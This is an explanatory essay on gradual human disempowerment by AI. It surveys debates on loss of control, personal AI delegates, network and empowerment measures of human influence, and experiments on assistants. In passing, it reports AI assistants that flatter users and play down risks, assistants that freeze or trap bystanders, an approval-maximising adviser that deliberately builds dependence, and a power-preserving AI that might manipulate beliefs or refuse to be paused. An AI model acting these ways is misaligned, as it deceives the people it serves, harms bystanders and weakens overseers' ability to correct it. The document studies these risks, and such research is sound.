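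One reply is that income from property depends more on the state than it seems to. A change in the law or a failure to enforce it could ruin someone who lives entirely on investments, while a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living. Legal ownership may also give little practical control. For example, the King doesn't decide how Britain's tax revenue is spent, even though the tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs.

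The example of the King supports the thesis less well than it first appears to. British monarchs lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, and everyone involved could see the struggle. If AI owners resisted as hard as those kings did, they would be unlikely to lose control without noticing.

Competition is a more serious threat to owners who want to stay in charge. Suppose two groups of firms start equal in size. People approve every major decision in the first group, which grows by 5% a year, while AI makes the decisions in the second, which grows by 10%. The supervised firms make up 28% of the total after 20 years and 9% after 50. But if supervision instead has a single upfront cost, such as 10% of a firm's value, and both groups then grow at the same rate, the supervised firms keep 47% of the total indefinitely. Much of the dispute is about whether staying in charge slows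 an organisation down permanently or has a one-time cost. An owner could also let AI run the business but keep the right to decide how to spend the profits, which might cost almost nothing.

Davidson concludes that a few people holding nearly all the power is a likelier danger than every human losing influence. In notes he describes as very rough, he guesses that humans all losing influence even though AI systems are aligned, meaning that they do what the people responsible for them intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Daily life for the 90 people in the example above might be much the same whether a few people kept power or everyone lost it, but the remedies would differ. Breaking up companies or spreading ownership could help against concentrated human power, but would do much less if competition forced every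 owner to give up control.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate structure for AI agents, makes the political version of this objection. It argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegating decisions from losing influence. People can keep formal authority after they lose real influence, but they also often delegate decisions without losing influence, as long as they can change the goals and the rules or take the decision back.

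Suppose a town lets an AI system plan its bus routes and the council can overrule it. In the first year, this is ordinary delegation. After ten years, the council may have no planners left and no way to judge an alternative. It could still legally overrule the system, but doing so would be much harder. The council could preserve its influence by keeping a few planners and occasionally running the buses without the system, at some cost.

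People also don't need to control an AI system directly to control what they care about, an idea developed in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Airline passengers, for example, can't fly the plane, but they choose where to go and can refuse to travel with an unsafe airline. Davidson goes further, arguing that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake because people are often selfish or incompetent. But better decisions wouldn't by themselves show that people had kept their influence, because a system can serve people well for years and still leave them unable to correct it when it stops doing so.

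### Would an aligned AI warn people or refuse?

If AI systems are truthful and very capable, leaders of governments and AI companies can ask whether they are about to lose control. Davidson expects them to ask and act on the answer. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would have to agree. AI could help them draft an agreement and check that everyone kept to it.

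A warning helps only if people can act on it together. Diners in the restaurant example would still have reason to double-book even if they knew the harm it did. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, a shared warning made traffic worse. A few leaders who deal with one another repeatedly are more likely to act together than a hundred strangers, but each would still have to trust that rivals weren't secretly pressing ahead.

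An AI system could also refuse to help with steps towards disempowerment, but most of these would look harmless, such as automating ten office jobs or speeding up a purchase. A system that refused all such requests would be nearly useless and would overrule the people it was supposed to serve. To refuse only the steps that mattered, a system would have to identify them in advance.

People may not want the warnings, either. Davidson describes this possibility in the strongest case he can make for the thesis he doubts. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of others adapt their models for sale. Customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and providers meet that demand. Some people still pay for truthful AI, but others treat their warnings as an attack. The people who take the risk seriously also start fewer AI companies and lose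 ground to those who don't.

Davidson thinks society could respond to these problems as they appear, because a gradual process leaves time to learn, and he expects AI to help with the research. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about timing. He thinks people could lose any realistic way to recover their influence years before they suffer obvious harm, and that this could take less than five to ten years. They disagree partly about whether early losses can be reversed, so it is important to test reversals while the stakes are low.

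### Can personal delegates protect people?

If companies and governments use powerful AI, people could have powerful AI delegates of their own. Obadia (2026) imagines agents that faithfully represent people and negotiate for them cheaply, and Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, also offers an optimistic view of a decentralised society with advanced AI. But the delegates would have to be on people's side, and an agent may serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers along with its user's. Stocker and Lehr (2025) call these parties "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

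Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, propose agents that users control. They warn that agents controlled by the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce would increase surveillance and make those companies' services harder to leave. User-controlled agents would need broad public access to computing and to capable models that these companies don't own, as well as open technical standards and market regulation.

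Even perfectly loyal delegates might not preserve people's influence, because companies and states would have delegates too (Kulveit 2025, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*). In Kulveit's illustration, people hold 60% of the world's capacity to pursue goals, and companies and states hold 20% each. If AI makes every person twice as capable but companies and states five times as capable, people's share falls to 37.5%, although everyone can do more than before.

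Rich companies already hire better lawyers than most of their customers can afford, and Kulveit expects AI to make the imbalance worse. Companies today rely on human thinking, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit them. They also lose time and information as their employees coordinate. AI could remove both limits, because a company can pay for stronger models and design its agents to share information and plans. Individuals' agents would find it harder to act together because they serve different people with different goals.

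Kulveit also notes that better bargaining can't solve problems with how people's preferences form. If AI-made culture persuades someone to want something that harms them, a faithful delegate will pursue it.

Each of these points has a reasonable answer. A stronger agent doesn't necessarily take everything. In Anthropic's market for second-hand goods, having the weaker model cost people only a few dollars on a typical item. A lawsuit or a long contract might reward a stronger agent much more, and Kulveit acknowledges it isn't clear how differences in ability affect bargaining. Experiments that match cheap delegates against expensive ones at different stakes would help to settle this.

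Delegates might also make it easier for individuals to cooperate. Suppose a company overcharges a million customers by $20 each, and pursuing a complaint costs $200. No customer has a reason to complain alone. If their delegates each contribute 50 cents, they have $500,000 to spend on a joint case worth $20 million. Every customer would still prefer the others to pay, so the delegates would need a way to make binding commitments. They would also need to contact one another, which a company could prevent if it controlled the agents or the platform. The open standards that Kapoor and colleagues want would therefore affect people's collective power as well as their freedom to switch providers.

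Davidson expects preferences to correct themselves to some extent, because people whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who flourished. This seems plausible for harms like addiction, where the damage shows within a few years and some people avoid it. It is less convincing if nearly everyone's preferences shift together, because few people would be left for comparison.

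Kulveit and his co-authors recommended developing personal delegates, and he still thinks they help at the margin. But he thinks people also need something like a state that aims to strengthen its citizens. The state is itself one of the institutions that, according to the thesis, would drift away from people, so citizens would have to secure such a state while governments still depended on them.

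### What would count against the thesis

A useful test of the thesis has to check whether decisions still change when people want them to, particularly after AI has replaced much of the work that made people necessary. Rising incomes wouldn't refute the thesis, since people could live well while losing influence. Regular elections wouldn't either, because formal rights survive in Kulveit and colleagues' account.

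The closest existing comparison is states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Many are undemocratic, as the thesis would predict, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government has another source of money. However, Norway still needs its people to work, and a fully automated country might not.

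Economic data can't yet settle the question. Workers' share of output in American business fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But the share had been falling since about 2000, long before AI agents could have contributed much. If AI pushed it far lower, and governments responded by taxing AI profits and protecting people who had lost their jobs, that would be strong evidence against the claim that people's influence depends on their work. If firms that kept people in charge of important decisions held their market share for years against firms that didn't, that would also be evidence against the thesis.

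Repeated cases in which people took control back would also be evidence against the idea that a loss of influence in one domain spreads to others. Instacart's decision to end its price tests is a small example, though Instacart still needs its customers. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws that large technology companies had lobbied for. The vote shows that companies with wealth from AI don't always get the policies they want. That December, however, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such a defeat for the companies may not last, so a single case isn't enough to judge by.

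## Network measures of human influence and separation

The Senate's vote on state AI laws is one case in one domain. To tell whether people are losing influence over markets, culture and politics at the same time, researchers would need a measure that means the same thing in all of them. Equilibria Network, which treats markets, discussions and votes alike as networks, proposed one in 2026. The participants are points, and a link joins two of them if one influences the other. The group suggests tracking three quantities wherever AI agents take part alongside people:

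- whether people or agents occupy the bridges that connect one mechanism to another, such as a market to a legislature
- how fast agents reach agreement among themselves, compared with people
- whether the weakest point of the network lies between people and agents

The last two come from a matrix called the graph Laplacian.

### How the weakest point sets the pace

Suppose Ann, Bo and Cem have to settle a repair budget. Ann and Cem both talk to Bo, but not to each other. Let W be the matrix of link weights, with a 1 for each pair who talk and a 0 elsewhere. Let D be the matrix with each person's total link weight on its diagonal, which is 1 for Ann, 2 for Bo and 1 for Cem. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W:

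| | Ann | Bo | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bo | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Cem | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose also that each person's figure moves towards the figure of everyone they talk to, at a rate equal to the link weight times the gap between the two figures. If x lists the three figures, its rate of change is −Lx.

The eigenvectors of L are patterns of opinion that keep their shape as they shrink, each at a rate given by its eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector is complete agreement, which never changes. The second smallest is λ₂, also called the spectral gap, and its eigenvector is the Fiedler vector. For this committee, λ₂ is 1 and the Fiedler vector is +1 for Ann, 0 for Bo and −1 for Cem. If Ann wants $12,000, Bo $10,000 and Cem $8,000, their disagreement has this shape. After one unit of time, the $4,000 gap between Ann and Cem has fallen to 37%,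 or about $1,470. In any connected network, the most persistent disagreement takes 1/λ₂ units to fall to 37%. If Ann and Cem also talked to each other, λ₂ would be 3, and the gap would fall to about $200 after one unit.

There is another way to define λ₂, which makes it easier to check. For any pattern x,

xᵀLx = sum over all links of weight × (difference between the two ends)²

and λ₂ is the smallest value of xᵀLx / xᵀx for any pattern whose entries add up to zero and aren't all zero. Here xᵀx is the sum of the squared entries. The Fiedler vector reaches this minimum by giving similar values to members with strong links and changing sign where the links are weak. It can therefore find a split from the links alone, even if nobody knows which participants are human.

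The placement of links can matter far more than their number. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) describes networks of 1,000 members with ten links each. λ₂ can be more than 1,500 times as large when some links reach distant members as when links join only near neighbours.

### Four people and four agents

Equilibria Network illustrates its proposal with a market of four people and four agents. Traders follow others of their own kind through links of weight 1, and only two links of weight 0.1 join the groups. The published value of λ₂ is 0.19, which can't be right. To check it, give every person the value +1 and every agent −1. These values add up to zero, so they set an upper limit on λ₂. Links within a group contribute nothing, because both ends have the same value. Each cross link contributes 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, so

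λ₂ ≤ (0.4 + 0.4) / 8 = 0.1

A λ₂ of 0.19 would take about four such links, or two of twice the weight, though the exact value depends on where the links attach. The published next eigenvalue, 2.0, fits groups in which each trader follows two others in a ring. In such groups, two links that have no person or agent in common give a λ₂ of 0.095 to 0.098.

| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ | 0.19 | Just under 0.1 |
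| Time for a gap between the groups to fall to 37% | About 5 units | Just over 10 units |
| Time for a gap within a group to fall to 37% | 0.5 units | 0.5 units |

With the correction, people and agents take about 20 times as long to agree with each other as with their own kind, instead of 10 times. The Fiedler vector still gives all the people one sign and all the agents the opposite sign, so the correction strengthens the example. But the example's designers deliberately made the links between people and agents weak, so it shows that the method can recover a known split, and real markets may have no such split.

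### Speed and influence

Equilibria Network's own model doesn't support its inference that if agents agree faster, they will set the price and people will drift towards it. Olfati-Saber and colleagues prove that when every link works equally in both directions, the average value never changes and everyone ends up at it. If the four people start at $100 and the four agents at $120, all eight finish at $110. Making the agents' links to one another a thousand times stronger would help them agree with one another sooner, but the final price would still be $110 and each trader would still have an eighth of the influence over it.

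The a/(a + b) formula for discussions implies that agents gain influence when people listen to them more than they listen to people. Equilibria Network describes its cross links as a person occasionally watching an agent's prices, but the links in its matrix run both ways. If the agents never watched people's prices, everyone would finish at $120.

More links can create the same imbalance. If traders repeatedly adopt the average price of those they follow, weighted by the links, each trader's influence is proportional to their total link weight. Olfati-Saber and colleagues show this, as do Golub and Jackson (2008) in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*. If people stay in their ring but every agent follows all three other agents, the agents have about 60% of the influence. Each agent now divides its attention among more agents, which leaves less for people.

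Speed matters when the rules favour whichever group settles first. Suppose the price becomes final as soon as either group agrees internally, and the agents do so after 1.5 units of time. By then, people have pulled the agents' figure down from $120 to only about $118.60. If every person had started $10 higher, the final price would have been about 70 cents higher, compared with $5 higher if the market had waited for everyone. Comparing speeds is therefore informative about races between trading firms on the London Stock Exchange, which are decided in millionths of a second, but much less so about a committee that waits for its slowest member.

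### What a change in λ₂ can mean

Equilibria Network expects λ₂ to rise when agents join a network and form dense links with one another and with key people. Whether it does depends on the links to people. If links with a total weight of c join n people to m agents, the same kind of check gives

λ₂ ≤ c(1/n + 1/m)

Five people who all talk to one another have a λ₂ of 5. If five agents that are also all linked to one another join through a single link of weight 1, λ₂ falls to 0.4 or less. Keeping it at 5 would take at least 13 of the 25 possible links between people and agents. The people still talk to one another as before, so λ₂ falls because of the new bottleneck between the two groups, not because human discussion has slowed.

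A rise in λ₂ isn't necessarily good for people either. Agents that relay messages between two distant groups of people could raise λ₂ while making both groups depend on the agents.

The proposed ratio of λ₂ among agents to λ₂ among people can also be large just because there are more agents than people. In a fully linked group where every link has a weight of 1, λ₂ equals the number of members, so 10 people have a λ₂ of 10, 1,000 agents have a λ₂ of 1,000, and the ratio is 100. This assumes that an agent can follow 999 others as closely as a person follows nine. If every member instead has the same amount of attention, a total weight of 1, and divides it equally among the others, λ₂ is 1.11 for the people and 1.00 for the agents, and the ratio falls to 0.9.

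A ratio of about 100 can also come from a real difference in how the groups are organised. A ring of 16 members has a λ₂ of 0.152, according to *Minimal Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Abelian Groups* (2026), while 16 fully linked members have a λ₂ of 16. Anyone using the ratio would need to compare groups of the same size, measure both on the same time scale and decide whether to treat members' attention as limited.

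Golub and Jackson explain why extra links may not speed up agreement. Someone with nine friends of their own type and one of another gets 10% of their new opinion from the other type. With 18 and two, the share is still 10%, so disagreement between the types lasts just as long. Golub and Jackson also applied the averaging model to friendship networks from more than 80 high schools, where the time to reach agreement depended on segregation much as they had predicted.

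For two groups of equal size, the share of the gap that remains after each round of this version of averaging equals the segregation index. At an index of 0.8, the gap takes about three rounds to halve, and at 0.98 it takes 34. For two such groups, λ₂ therefore adds little to the simpler index if the platform knows which participants are agents.

### Reading the Fiedler vector

A platform could calculate the Fiedler vector for all its accounts, verify a random sample of them, and check whether the people and agents in the sample have opposite signs. Two precautions would prevent most false alarms. First, the platform should investigate a split only when λ₂ is much smaller than the next eigenvalue, because the vector always divides a network into positive and negative entries, even without a bottleneck. In the eight-trader market, λ₂ is under 0.1 and the next eigenvalue is 2. In a fully linked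 group of eight, every eigenvalue except the first is 8, so a computer returns an arbitrary split. Second, the platform should check for other explanations. If agents mostly book flights and people mostly buy furniture, a split between products will look like a split between people and agents.

A test that uses only the Fiedler vector can miss a split between people and agents, because that vector shows only the network's main bottleneck. Suppose a market covers two countries, each with equal numbers of people and agents, and the links between countries are half as strong as those between people and agents. The Fiedler vector will then separate the countries, and the split between people and agents will appear only in the next eigenvector.

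### Who sits on the bridges

Equilibria Network measures bridging positions by betweenness, which is how often a member lies on the shortest paths between others (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, 2026). It proposes comparing people's betweenness with that of AI agents at the points where mechanisms meet. *Coalition Structure and Polarization in Parliamentary Voting Networks* (2026) already uses high betweenness to identify Italian members of parliament who connect different voting communities.

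Suppose four traders all know one another, four officials all know one another, and only Dana knows both groups. The shortest path between any trader and any official runs through Dana, so Dana's betweenness score is 16, one for each trader-official pair. If an AI agent then arrives with the same contacts, each of these pairs has two equally short paths, and Dana and the agent score 8 each. Their scores would be the same even if the agent replied within a second and everybody had stopped asking Dana.

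Alternatively, Dana lets the agent deal with the officials, so messages pass from the traders through Dana and then the agent to the officials. Dana's score rises from 16 to 20 because Dana now also lies between the traders and the agent. Yet the agent controls everything the officials hear. Equilibria Network's comparison would reveal this, since people's share of the total falls from 100% to 50%, but a regulator that tracked only Dana's score would see an improvement.

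Hemmatian and colleagues expect that people who act as gatekeepers to networks of AI agents will become central in mixed teams. Such a person has a high centrality score whether they check each message carefully or forward everything unread.

Betweenness is based on shortest paths. That suits a complaint that someone forwards to the right official, but it is a poor guide to how opinions spread when people gradually move toward the average view of those around them. Golub and Jackson find that in large random networks, segregation barely changes the average shortest path length, though it can greatly slow down this averaging.

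### Warning signs, not requirements

Equilibria Network describes its three conditions as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human agency. Calling them necessary is too strong, because people can keep their influence when a condition fails. In a fully linked group of five people and five agents, every betweenness score is zero because nobody lies between anybody else, but with mutual listening each person still has a tenth of the influence. Agents can also agree a hundred times faster than people without gaining any weight in the final average. If a residents' association kept agents out of its forum, there would be a clean split between people and agents, but its members would still decide everything discussed there.

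The second part of the claim is right, and the group gives good reasons for it. Agents can choose or frame the options people see without changing who is linked to whom. Someone who casts the deciding vote after reading a slanted AI summary has a large effect on the outcome, but may only be passing on the influence of whoever shaped the summary.

The averaging model also leaves out participants who anticipate one another's moves, form alliances or seek out bridging positions. Equilibria Network considers these the most important cases for AI safety. Equilibria Network also has no rule yet for combining the networks of a market, a discussion and a vote into one, which is necessary for measuring bridges between mechanisms.

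### The same eigenvalues, opposite results

Knowing all of a network's eigenvalues may not be enough to tell whether communication helps. Wu (2026), in *When Does Communication Help*, showed this with 12 simulated agents that had to work out which of two states was true. Each agent received a useful number, which pointed to the right answer 72.6% of the time, and a useless number, which varied much more widely. Part of the useless number was the same for every agent. The agents exchanged messages with their neighbours for four rounds and then based their answers on the updated useful number.

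Wu compared two ways of combining messages. In one, each agent's useful number became its original value plus 0.8 times the average of its neighbours' useful numbers. In the other, the agent added 0.5 times that average and 0.3 times the average of the useless numbers. As matrices, the two rules are

| | From useful | From useless |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: useful number | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rule A: useless number | 0 | 0.2 |
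| Rule B: useful number | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rule B: useless number | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both rules have the eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, and the eigenvalues of the full systems match too. But communication raised accuracy to 91.2% under rule A and lowered it to 65.9% under rule B. Under rule B, the useless number affected everybody's answer, and averaging couldn't remove the error the answers shared. Any formula that uses only the eigenvalues predicts the same accuracy for both systems, so it will be wrong by 12.6 percentage points or more for at least one of them.

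Wu chose these conditions as a stress test, so the results show that such failures are possible but don't show that they are common. The results also concern accuracy rather than influence. Still, a regulator who saw a network reach agreement quickly couldn't tell from λ₂ whether its members were sharing evidence or spreading an error.

An average can also improve while some groups do worse. In another of Wu's experiments, small neural networks formed four communities, some of which received biased evidence. In 74 of 576 comparisons, messages between communities raised average accuracy by more than one percentage point but lowered accuracy in the communities with unbiased evidence by more than one point. For the same reason, it would make sense to report results for people and agents separately in a mixed market.

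### Do language models behave like the averaging model?

The averaging model predicts how fast language models agree better than it predicts what they agree on. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many rounds of discussion it took for disagreement to halve. The results closely matched the prediction from a related eigenvalue, but the groups didn't settle on the predicted opinion. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) reports 40 trials on eight networks. In the seven networks where differences between agents collapsed, the time this took had a rank correlation of 0.93 with 1/λ₂. Seven networks are a small sample, and none of the five runs on the eighth, a ring, had a confirmed collapse.

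Dhayalkar (2026) reaches a much more negative conclusion in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. In 73,080 exchanges, he measured how eight open models changed their confidence in a claim after receiving another opinion. He then used the results to simulate groups of 10,000 agents on 27 networks. Neither λ₂ nor the average number of links explained any of the variation in the groups' final opinions.

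The title overstates this result. In the averaging model, λ₂ determines only how fast a group agrees, so it would not be expected to predict the final opinion. A more serious problem for the model is that the starting opinions sometimes didn't affect the final opinion either. With the two smallest models, groups that began with 30% average confidence in a claim ended with the same confidence as groups that began with 70%. Each exchange raised their confidence slightly, whether the claim was true or false. Groups running on four of the eight models came to believe false claims.

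When the opinions in an exchange were far apart, agents moved away from the other opinion in about 5% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging the two opinions can't produce such a move. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network altered final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model altered it by up to 82 points.

If a group's conclusion comes mainly from its model's own drift, the participants' starting opinions can't account for it. An influence measure that divides 100% among the participants would then credit them with influence they didn't have. But Dhayalkar tested only fairly small models, in groups that contained no people. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes controlled experiments that place people and agents in the same networks, but the early findings only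 suggest a link between a group's make-up and its polarisation.

### What votes in Congress show

Legislatures are a good place to test these methods because they publish how each member voted. In *Legislators’ roll-call voting behavior increasingly corresponds to intervals in the political spectrum*, Schoch and Brandes (2020) studied the US Senate from 1949 to May 2020. They linked two senators if they voted the same way significantly more often than expected from overall voting patterns. The Fiedler vector of this network separated the parties without using party labels. Since the 104th Congress, which began in 1995, the average Democrat and the average Republican have been more than 1.5 apart on a scale where the maximum is 2.

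Equilibria Network cites this research as evidence that Senate voting has become essentially one-dimensional since then. Schoch and Brandes found one-dimensional voting in only six of the 13 Senates. They counted a Senate as one-dimensional if they could represent each senator as a segment of a single line, so that two segments overlapped exactly when the two senators had a link. Five of the other seven needed two dimensions.

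Other network methods show the same growing division. *First-passage times to quantify and compare structural correlations and heterogeneity* (2020) follows a random walk from member to member, with steps more likely between members who often vote alike. The time the walk takes to get from one party to the other has risen in both chambers since the 1970s.

The effect of such a division on the stability of decisions is less clear. Equilibria Network suggests that the effect of a small change in one voter's preference grows in proportion to 1/λ₂, so a divided electorate would be easy to tip. But in the symmetric averaging model, a change in one person's starting opinion shifts the final average by the same amount whatever λ₂ is. A small λ₂ matters when the pressure continues. If a campaign keeps pushing the four people in the example market up by $1 per unit of time and the four agents down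 by $1, the gap between them settles at about $20, compared with about $2 if λ₂ were 1. Equilibria Network calls voting the least developed part of its proposal, because a different voting rule can change what the eigenvalues mean.

Historical evidence doesn't support a simple link between division and instability either. In *Party Polarization in Congress*, Waugh, Pei and colleagues (2009) measured division by modularity, which compares the strength of ties within groups with the strength expected by chance. Control of the House of Representatives changed more often after Congresses with medium modularity than after those with low or high modularity. They suggest that the minority in a sharply divided House has little chance of breaking the majority's unity. The results for the Senate were weak. The study also looked at changes of majority at elections, not at how easily one vote could be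 flipped.

These studies support using network methods to find camps, but give much weaker support for using them to measure influence. The links represent agreement, and two senators can vote alike for years without either persuading the other. For markets, Equilibria Network points to work on Federal Reserve announcements, asset pricing and volatility forecasts. That work concerns how prices behave, not how much influence human traders still have.

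### Links that nobody can see

Researchers applying the measures to a real market have to decide what counts as a link, and their choices can change the result. *Polarization in Networks* (2020) shows that the same votes can form a network of representatives or a network of votes, and the two networks may differ in measured polarisation. *Analyzing and visualizing polarization and balance with signed networks* (2022) counts an absence from Congress as a vote against, while Schoch and Brandes leave out senators who missed more than half the votes. Phillips et al. (2021) point out that senators may influence one another differently on finance than on defence, so a single network could combine two real ones.

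Small errors matter because λ₂ depends heavily on the few weak links between groups. In the eight-trader market, overlooking one of the two cross links would halve λ₂ and double the estimated time for the groups to agree. False links have the opposite effect. In a Senate of 100 members, which has 4,950 pairs, the 5% significance threshold that Schoch and Brandes used could falsely link up to about 250 pairs by chance alone.

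AI agents make influence harder to infer because copies of one model can act alike without communicating, as they did in the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. Anyone who inferred links from those agents' choices would have drawn a dense network with a high λ₂, when the real network had no links and a λ₂ of 0. Equilibria Network acknowledges that researchers usually have to infer influence from correlations, and that the links change as participants respond to one another.

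A platform can avoid some of this guesswork by running an experiment. For example, a marketplace using play money could add $10 to the agents' prices it shows to a random half of its human traders, with their prior consent. If those traders then bid $2 more on average than the other half, people close about a fifth of a gap between themselves and the agents. Repeating the test by altering the human prices shown to agents would measure how far agents move towards people. The two results would directly estimate how much each group influences the other, which neither λ₂ nor the Fiedler vector can do.

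## Measures based on people's options, conversations and economic data

An experiment with play money can measure how much people influence prices in one marketplace. Other measures are based on a single person's options, conversations between people and AI, or statistics about a whole economy.

### Counting what a person can bring about

Empowerment, proposed by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005, measures in bits how much a person's available actions can change what happens next. It is based on mutual information, which here is how much knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about what follows. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over every way the person could choose among the actions, so it reflects what they could do regardless of what they usually do.

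When every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. A tenant who can book a shared laundry room on any of four evenings, and always gets the evening she picks, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. Suppose a neighbour's AI agent then moves all Monday bookings to Tuesday and all Wednesday bookings to Thursday. She can still make four different requests, but only two results remain, so she has 1 bit. Unreliable results also lower the score. A switch with two positions gives 1 bit if it always works, but only 0.53 bits if it does the opposite one time in ten.

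A person can have a high empowerment score and still be unable to get what they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer an interface full of irrelevant settings to one that lets a person reach every goal they might have. A lamp with 1,024 colours provides 10 bits and a heater's on-off switch only 1, but someone in a cold flat needs the heater. The forum post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a remote control for the whole universe with unlabelled buttons.

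Heitzig and Potham therefore count goals instead of results:

power = log₂ (sum over all goals of (chance of reaching the goal)^ζ)

Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, two goals that a person can always reach give a score of 1, while four goals that the person reaches half the time give 0. Somebody has to decide which goals to count. It can also be risky to have an AI system optimize a measure like this. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems use a metric of human power to share power fairly among people and over time, but acknowledges that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused.

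For monitoring a real service, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a minimum for users' influence, measured as empowerment, from how often users achieve their goals and how often they would do so by chance. Suppose each user has one of four equally common, mutually exclusive goals, so 25% of users would succeed by chance. If 90% succeed, their empowerment is at least 1.37 bits. If an update cuts the success rate to 50%, the minimum drops to 0.21 bits. The service would have to ask some users what they wanted, since its logs may not record this.

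### Help for one person at another's expense

An assistant can reduce the empowerment of people it doesn't work for. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues call this bystander disempowerment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). Their example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. In the town where agents booked tables at every restaurant, the eighty parties without a table were also bystanders.

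Yang and colleagues built simulated five-by-five boards with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square, earn a point for reaching it and get a new goal elsewhere. An assistant helps the user by moving boxes. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help reach it. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected the situation three steps later, then compared this with the same measure when the assistant acted at random.

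| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: assistant maximised user's empowerment | Bystander lost influence: assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of boards | 49% of boards |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant's objective included harming the bystander. Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal square or blocked a narrow passage. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze a bystander who came near the user, probably because they treated the bystander's movements as interference. The choice of objective made a clear difference only for the two more powerful kinds of assistant.

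The lowest figure is harder to interpret because the trained assistant is compared with a random one. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander presumably does so sometimes, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless. The percentages also count boards rather than measure the size of the loss, and the simulated bystanders never learned to avoid the assistant. The experiment shows that helpful assistants can take away other people's options, but not how often this happens in an office.

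Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment on 52% of the 106 boards where bystanders had lost influence, and made no significant difference on the rest. The user earned fewer points. With many bystanders, an assistant would need to know what each of them could do, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

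### When following advice becomes a habit

People can ignore any single piece of advice, but over time they may stop checking it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. His index compares what a person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can still achieve now, judged by their original goals:

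loss = effects of past steering + loss of guaranteed control − benefit of helpful advice

Past steering includes advice that led the person to sell a house they can't buy back. Guaranteed control is what the person could still secure if the adviser gave the worst possible advice from now on. The index subtracts the benefit of helpful advice, so a good adviser can make the index negative.

The central quantity is reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Oberman proves that guaranteed control never rises as reliance increases, whatever the person's goals. The loss of guaranteed control is at most proportional to reliance, so an adviser has to gain influence before it can reduce that control. This limit is useful only when reliance is low. For example, if each round counts 5% less than the one before, the limit no longer rules out a total loss once reliance reaches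 5%.

Oberman then works out when an adviser that maximises its users' approval would build up their reliance. In his example, a message that encourages dependence immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01. The extra reliance adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round, with each round again counting 5% less. In a session of 15 rounds, sending such a message first adds back 0.097 points, less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds it adds back 0.102, so the adviser sends it. If the relationship had no end, the adviser would send 64 such messages in a row, and about 47% of the person's behaviour would then follow its advice, even though a safety check on the first day would have found no reliance.

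These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that real reliance grows this way. The model assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, and that the person either obeys or follows a plan that ignores the advice. It leaves out cases such as a driver who hears an odd recommendation, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. It also leaves out changes in what people want and how skills weaken when people don't use them. Measuring the index for a real person would require knowing how well they would have done without the adviser, which researchers could estimate by withholding advice at random.

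### One and a half million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* measured something closer to everyday use, which it calls situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI assistant might wrongly tell them that the land is scrub, pressure them into caring less about nature than they really do, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

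By this definition, losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so people who use GPS and can't navigate by the stars haven't lost anything important. On Oberman's index, depending on GPS would reduce their guaranteed control, although good directions could make up for it.

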